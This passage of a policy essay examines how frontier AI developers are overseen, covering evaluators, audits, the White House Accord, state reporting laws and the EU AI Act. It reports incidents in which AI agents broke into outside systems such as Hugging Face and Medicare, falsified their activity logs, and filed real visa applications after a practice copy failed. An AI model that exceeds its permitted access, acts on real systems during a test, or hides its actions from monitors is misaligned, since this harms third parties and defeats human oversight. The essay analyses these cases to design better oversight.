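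Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, complained at Kessler's hearing that the government was making major policy through private letters to individual companies. A supporter of review can reply that abolishing the June framework would not help, because the letter to Anthropic did not depend on it. Published criteria would make favouritism easier to detect.

Secrecy may also help large companies, because a small company cannot prepare for a test when it doesn't know whether it will have to take it. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, points out that the companies that have read the rules are large, and that officials largely left out open-source developers, who let anyone download their models. Fortune (2026) reports that only a handful of companies were present when officials discussed the framework.

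Few small companies build models powerful enough to qualify for review. According to a Politico report cited in Semafor's *View*, the review would apply only to the top models from American developers and exempt cheaper ones. That would spare small companies the cost of review, but it would also leave out any foreign or inexpensive model that turns out to be good at hacking. A young company that hopes to build a frontier model next year still needs to know the rules before it raises money.

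A third group wants the government to test models without deciding whether they can be released. This is the White House's official position, and the Semafor column makes the best case for it. Nobody yet knows how to certify an AI model as safe, and private companies understand the subject better than officials do. Early access could still let the government start repairing its own systems before criminals get the same abilities. Testing models without approving them also avoids giving the public false confidence in them.

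Government testing without any power over release works well as long as the company and the officials agree about what the tests mean. In June they disagreed, and the government had to choose between accepting Anthropic's judgement and imposing an export ban under a law written for another purpose. Without power over release, it will face the same choice whenever a developer goes ahead despite a serious warning. A narrow emergency power, with a short time limit and a right of appeal, would fit the problem better than an export ban.

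The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) addresses a different weakness: the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. It proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, assess the government's tests, and that NIST publish criteria for choosing the first partners. These centres take no money from AI developers, but they work under contract to the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, so they might hesitate to tell the agency that its test was wrong. They could still catch technical errors that nobody outside the NSA can now see.

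The rules may change again soon. On 4 October Trump set up a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and gave it 120 days, until 1 February 2027, to recommend how to oversee AI. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026) reports that the force is considering requiring developers to report incidents. Unlike a review at release, that requirement could cover models used only by a company's employees.

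## Evaluators, auditors and compulsory reports at AI companies

Officials who review a model before release see it for a few weeks, near the end of its development. Outsiders have three main ways to learn what happens inside a developer the rest of the time. Embedded evaluators work inside the company with access close to an employee's. Auditors periodically check whether the company follows a set of rules. Reporting laws require the company to tell officials about incidents and risks, and in Europe officials can also demand information and test models themselves.

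| Arrangement | What the outsider sees | When | Who pays | What happens if they disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluator, as pledged in September 2026 | Roughly what an employee can see | Continuously | Possibly the company | The evaluator can warn or publish but cannot stop work |
| Auditor under the White House Accord | The company's safety controls | At intervals | The company | The accord has no legal penalty |
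| Incident report under state law | A short summary of a serious incident | Days after the company discovers it | The company writes it; the state pays officials to read it | The state can sue for a fine |
| European Commission inquiry | The documents and models it demands | On request | The Commission | Fines, and limits on selling the model in the EU |

### Evaluators inside the company

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators permanent access like an employee's. Sam Altman made the same commitment for OpenAI.

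Permanent access would be much better than the access outsiders have had. METR's access to four companies' internal models in early 2026 covered only one month. An evaluator who stayed could have seen the problems Anthropic's staff had with early versions of Mythos Preview after the 24-hour review had cleared the model. Evaluators would also see models that a company never releases.

It is harder to tell what the companies have done since September. Anthropic repeated its commitment in the October filing for its share offering, where a misleading statement could lead investors to sue, but the commitment alone does not show that an evaluator has started work.

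Amodei compared his plan to bank supervision, but Rosenbacke and colleagues think the plan lacks three features that make bank supervision work. The state or a levy pays the supervisor, so a bank cannot cut off the salary after a disagreement. The supervisor can move from a question to a warning to an order, in a sequence the bank knows in advance. It can also take actions such as freezing a product or blocking a dividend. But supervisors may not use even strong powers. Switzerland's regulator had worried about Credit Suisse for years but never used its strongest power before the bank collapsed over a weekend in 2023.

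An evaluator also has to find the right records. After OpenAI disclosed its agents' attack on Hugging Face in July, Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts of its own tests. It found three incidents, and later a fourth, in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. If each incident was in a single transcript, an evaluator who read 1,000 at random would have had less than a 3 per cent chance of seeing any of them. Anthropic knew what to look for because of OpenAI's disclosure. Evaluators at different companies could pass on such leads faster if their contracts allowed it.

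### Auditors and the White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed the White House Accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. According to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026), a Czech news report, the companies promised controls to track what their models can do, internal teams to run the controls, outside auditors, and an independent committee to supervise the teams. They have until the end of 2026 to create the teams and hire the auditors.

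The committee will judge whether the companies are keeping the agreement, and the companies want it to meet by 31 January 2027. The Super Intelligence Force, the federal task force on AI, has until 1 February to recommend how to oversee the technology, so it will have little experience of the agreement to learn from.

An audit against weak rules demands little of a company. Financial auditors compare a company's accounts with standards that other people wrote. The accord leaves companies to build their own controls, so an auditor could truthfully confirm that a company had followed weak ones. The companies also choose and pay the auditors. Rosenbacke and colleagues give the example of Arthur Andersen, which earned millions from the energy company Enron and approved its accounts before both firms collapsed. Huawei paid for its British evaluation centre and still received harsh reports, but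 the government approved the centre's programme of work.

Some state legislators want to put auditing into law. Illinois's SB 315 requires outside audits, so a developer could not drop them when they became inconvenient. In California, AB 1405, introduced in 2025, would make AI auditors enrol with a state agency and would let people report an auditor's misconduct.

California's SB 813, from the same year, would let the state approve private organisations to certify developers. As first drafted, it would also give certified developers a defence if someone sued them for harm. The defence would give companies a reason to seek certification, but also to choose the least demanding certifier.

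### What companies must report

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives a large developer 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" after discovering it. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, allows 72 hours. Kwon and Casper note that both laws also require quarterly summaries of the risks from internal use. But officials do not get the test data behind the summaries and have no independent way to check them.

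Few incidents may qualify as critical. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, explain that California, New York and Illinois use the same definition, which covers four kinds of incident. Three of them require actual harm, such as an injury. The fourth requires all of the following:

- The model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring.
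- This happens outside a test designed to provoke it.
- The incident shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

Arnold and Llerena doubted in July that the Hugging Face attack met all three conditions. Nobody had been physically hurt, and the public did not know whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that a United Nations panel has since found that the agents falsified their activity logs. That makes deception easier to establish, but a company could still argue that the attack did not show a greater risk of catastrophe.

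The definition creates a smaller version of the jurisdiction problem. A company must decide whether an incident involved deception or increased the risk of catastrophe before it has to report anything, but officials would need the report to judge that themselves. Arnold and Llerena propose requiring companies to report a wider range of events, including unexpected behaviour and failures of safeguards. A company busy containing an incident could send a short notice first and the details later. Reports currently need to include little more than the date and a brief summary, so officials might not learn how an agent escaped or whether it had happened before.

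The Frontier Model Forum (2026), an industry body, argues that companies should report near misses and false alarms through voluntary channels. It fears that a very broad legal duty to report would discourage them from sharing early warnings. This worry is reasonable if every report leads to a penalty or a headline, but less so if the reports are short, confidential notices. Voluntary sharing also lets a company stay silent about the near misses that would embarrass it most.

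Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, and it can act without waiting for a company to report an incident. It can demand documents from a developer and, if they are not enough, test the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. A developer that refuses or gives misleading answers risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also make the developer withdraw a model from the European market.

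Officials still have to know what to ask for. Kwon and Casper found that European rules require a detailed report on a model when it goes on the market, but for internal models the main document is a general account of the company's safety policy. The company also decides when a model has changed enough to need a new assessment.

### The Medicare files

On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent gained access to non-public files belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August, and the Australian government learned of it on 10 September, 84 days after it happened.

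Reporting deadlines normally start when a company discovers an incident. The table shows when a report would have been due if OpenAI had discovered the incident on the first or last day of August. The five-day limit comes from the EU's code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, and applies to serious cybersecurity breaches.

| Rule | Time allowed | Due if discovered on 1 August | Due if discovered on 31 August | Would it have applied? |
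|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | 15 days | 16 August | 15 September | Probably not, without an injury or a clear risk of catastrophe |
| New York's RAISE Act | 72 hours | 4 August | 3 September | No, because it was not yet in force |
| EU code of practice | 5 days | 6 August | 5 September | Unclear, because the files were Australian |
| Super Intelligence Force's statement | "Immediately" | 1 August | 31 August | No, because the Force issued it in October |

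It is not clear that any of these rules would have changed the dates. If New York's 72-hour limit had been in force and had covered the incident, it would have brought the report forward by at least a week. California's limit might have made no difference, because a company that discovered the incident on or after 26 August could have met it by reporting on 10 September. Reports under the state laws and the European code also go to state and European officials, who would have had to pass the news to Australia. Only the Force's statement calls for companies to tell the organisations affected.

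A faster report could have saved between 10 and 40 days. The other 44 to 74 days passed before OpenAI knew what had happened, and a reporting deadline would not have shortened that time. An embedded evaluator might have done so by searching the logs for connections to outside systems. But OpenAI's own engineers had full access and were still slow to understand the warning signs before the Hugging Face attack. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest recording the time between the first sign of a problem and a proper assessment of it. If companies had to publish that figure for every incident, a regulator could see which were slow to notice.

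### "Not optional"

In October 2026 Anthropic disclosed a similar delay. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a test in which a model had to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications, one in May and 19 in August. The department processed none of them. Anthropic discovered this in late September and told the department on 8 October.

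The leaders of the Super Intelligence Force responded the next day by requiring AI companies to disclose incidents involving their models immediately and repair any harm, and said this process "is not optional". Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026) published the full statement in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*. Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, calls the requirement a rare attempt by the administration to exert more power over AI developers.

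The statement calls notification a "critical national security obligation" but cites no statute. It refers to a memorandum of understanding with the leading laboratories, apparently the White House Accord, which is voluntary and which Trump described as only "morally binding". Curi and colleagues point out that the statement does not explain how the government would enforce the duty or what penalty a company would face if it failed to notify the government.

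The Force's own powers do not provide an obvious legal basis either. Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'*, citing the Wall Street Journal, describes the Force's job as coordinating federal work, examining existing laws and recommending how to respond to threats. According to MeriTalk, its chairman, Jay Clayton, cited the visa applications on 17 October, eight days after the statement, as a reason the Force was considering mandatory reporting. The Force would probably not need to consider this if companies already had a clear legal duty to report.

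The government was also still designing the reporting process in mid-October. Hoefer reports that the Force gave the task to Emil Michael, a Pentagon under secretary. The day after that assignment, three federal agencies published voluntary practices for handling incidents during training.

Officials can put pressure on a company in other ways. Clayton has argued that consumer-protection and product-liability laws already deal with harm from AI. According to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026), the Justice Department announced a task force on 5 November to coordinate its civil and criminal cases involving AI. These laws can punish a company for fraud or damage, but they do not generally require it to disclose information unasked. The threat of another export ban may be more persuasive, though a ban would be an ill-suited penalty for a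 late report.

The Force may also have urged agencies to limit the liability of companies that report critical incidents. The source, Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, is a software vendor's news page and so weak evidence. Limiting liability could make companies more honest, provided the protection covers only prompt and complete reports. Otherwise a company could wait until discovery was likely and then report to escape punishment.

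### Named owners, a supervisor and two clocks

In *Who Can Say No?*, Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that a named person should own every important decision at an AI company. Before acting, the company would record who supplied the evidence, who challenged it, who decided, and whether anyone could still reverse the decision. An outside supervisor would read the full record. The public would get a summary with the owner's name but not the names of those who objected. Each AI agent would also have a named owner, a stated purpose and an expiry date.

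A name alone would not have helped much at Boeing, where Michael Teal approved the redesign of MCAS without knowing the most important facts about it. The proposed record of evidence and objections is more useful because it could have shown what nobody had told him.

The second measure would replace the embedded evaluator with a supervisor who can stop work. The supervisor's team would have an employee's access, and its pay would come from a pooled fund. The person holding the power to stop work would not report to the chief executive. The team could halt three things:

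- a training run above a stated amount of computing power
- the release of a model above a stated level of ability
- the use of autonomous agents outside a sealed test environment.

A concern would go first to a named senior person, then to the board and finally to an independent body, with a time limit at each step. No contributor could provide more than 20 per cent of that body's funding, so it would need at least five contributors. This would make it harder for one company to threaten the body's budget.

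The third measure is to publish how long a company took to build each generation of models and how long an independent team took to check it. Suppose a company finishes a model every three months and one team needs four months to review each. After two years the company has built eight models and the team has finished reviewing five. The paper uses the term "review debt" for unresolved findings that a company carries into its next model. Each company would state in advance what reviewers must finish before it takes the next major step.

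The paper acknowledges that a long review can still be a bad one. Companies will also try to manipulate both figures, so the supervisor would measure the times itself. Even so, the figures could give directors and officials an early warning they could understand without technical training.

For now, Rosenbacke and colleagues ask companies only to publish who holds these powers, how they record decisions, and the two times. A company could do this on its own. The power to stop work would need a contract, and they admit that a company might withdraw from it just when stopping would mean losing years of work. They think lasting oversight will need a law. Three of the four also work on tools for reviewing decisions in this way, so they have a commercial interest in the idea.

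The supervisor's power over agents outside a sealed environment is the part most relevant to the Medicare case, but someone would still have had to notice that the agent had got out.

### Private overseers licensed by government

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that a government commission would license several private bodies to set safety standards and audit developers once a year. Developers could choose whether to take part and which body to use. Those that took part could not be sued for harm that other people caused by misusing their models, unless the developer had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent.

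Ball argues that specialised private bodies would know more about AI developers than an ordinary agency does, and that competition would encourage them to find better methods of oversight. The idea draws on an earlier paper by Jack Clark and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield. Clark co-founded Anthropic, one of the companies such bodies would oversee.

Developers may choose the most lenient body. To discourage this, Ball proposes that if a body neglects its work, the commission can cancel its licence, and every company the body covers loses its legal protection. A careful company would therefore have a reason to avoid a body that attracts careless ones.

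The risk of cancellation may not be enough to stop developers choosing a lenient body. Suppose a lenient body saves a developer $100 million a year compared with a strict one, and the legal protection is worth $2 billion. The developer would still have a financial reason to choose the lenient body unless it thought the yearly chance of cancellation was above 5 per cent.

The commission might also hesitate to cancel a body's licence. If most leading developers had joined that body, cancellation would expose all of them to lawsuits, including those that had done nothing wrong. Ball calls the power a blunt instrument and wants the commission to use it only for serious misconduct. But companies would then be safest in the lenient body with the most members. The commission could assign developers to bodies at random to stop them from seeking out lenient ones, but that would sacrifice the competition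 that Ball values.

Under the plan in *Who Can Say No?*, developers could not shop around in this way, because they would not choose their supervisor or pay it directly. Ball's plan offers developers much more in return for joining, which makes them more likely to take part. His private bodies could withdraw a developer's certificate, but the developer could still train and release models without one.

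Ball's plan deals better with internal models than most state laws do. He would regulate companies instead of individual models, so auditors could examine systems that are not on sale. The plan's legal protection also excludes harm from a company's own use of a model, such as when a model escapes during testing. If the agent that reached the Medicare files was working for OpenAI rather than a customer, people harmed by the breach could still sue the company.

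But yearly audits are slow. An incident on a random day would wait six months on average for the next audit, while OpenAI discovered the Medicare breach in less than three months. Legal protection would also remove a source of information, since lawsuits can force companies to release documents, as a shareholder's case did with Intel's board papers. Ball notes that most such cases end in dismissal or settlement, so few lead to public findings.

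### Employees who report problems

Auditors and regulators depend heavily on information from managers, but an employee can report to them directly. For example, any of the Boeing representatives who knew about the "catastrophic" simulator test could have told the FAA. Employees at an AI developer may likewise know about an internal model that no outsider has heard of.

Kwon and Casper report that California's SB 53 protects whistleblowers, while the version of New York's RAISE Act that the governor signed in December 2025 does not. The California protections cover employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer on another team who found a problem might have to rely on general employment law. SB 53 also requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel for complaints, which is useful only if the people who receive them are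 willing to act.

SB 53's special protection is also limited to reports of a substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk, or of a breach of the Act itself. A report that an agent had read Medicare files might not qualify, so an employee who told Australia in August could have been taking a serious personal risk. A broader law could protect anyone who reports in good faith that a model has entered outside systems without permission.

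Some AI researchers have spoken publicly despite the risks. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused AI laboratories of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads an Anthropic team that tests whether safety methods work, stayed but said the company did not yet have a plan for keeping superintelligent AI under control. The public can learn from such statements what experts fear, but an official investigating an incident needs to know which model was involved and where the logs are.

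An employee could give those details to a regulator in confidence. The regulator would need the legal power to demand the logs and technical staff to understand the details. An evaluator already working inside the company could check the tip the same day, without revealing that anyone had sent it.
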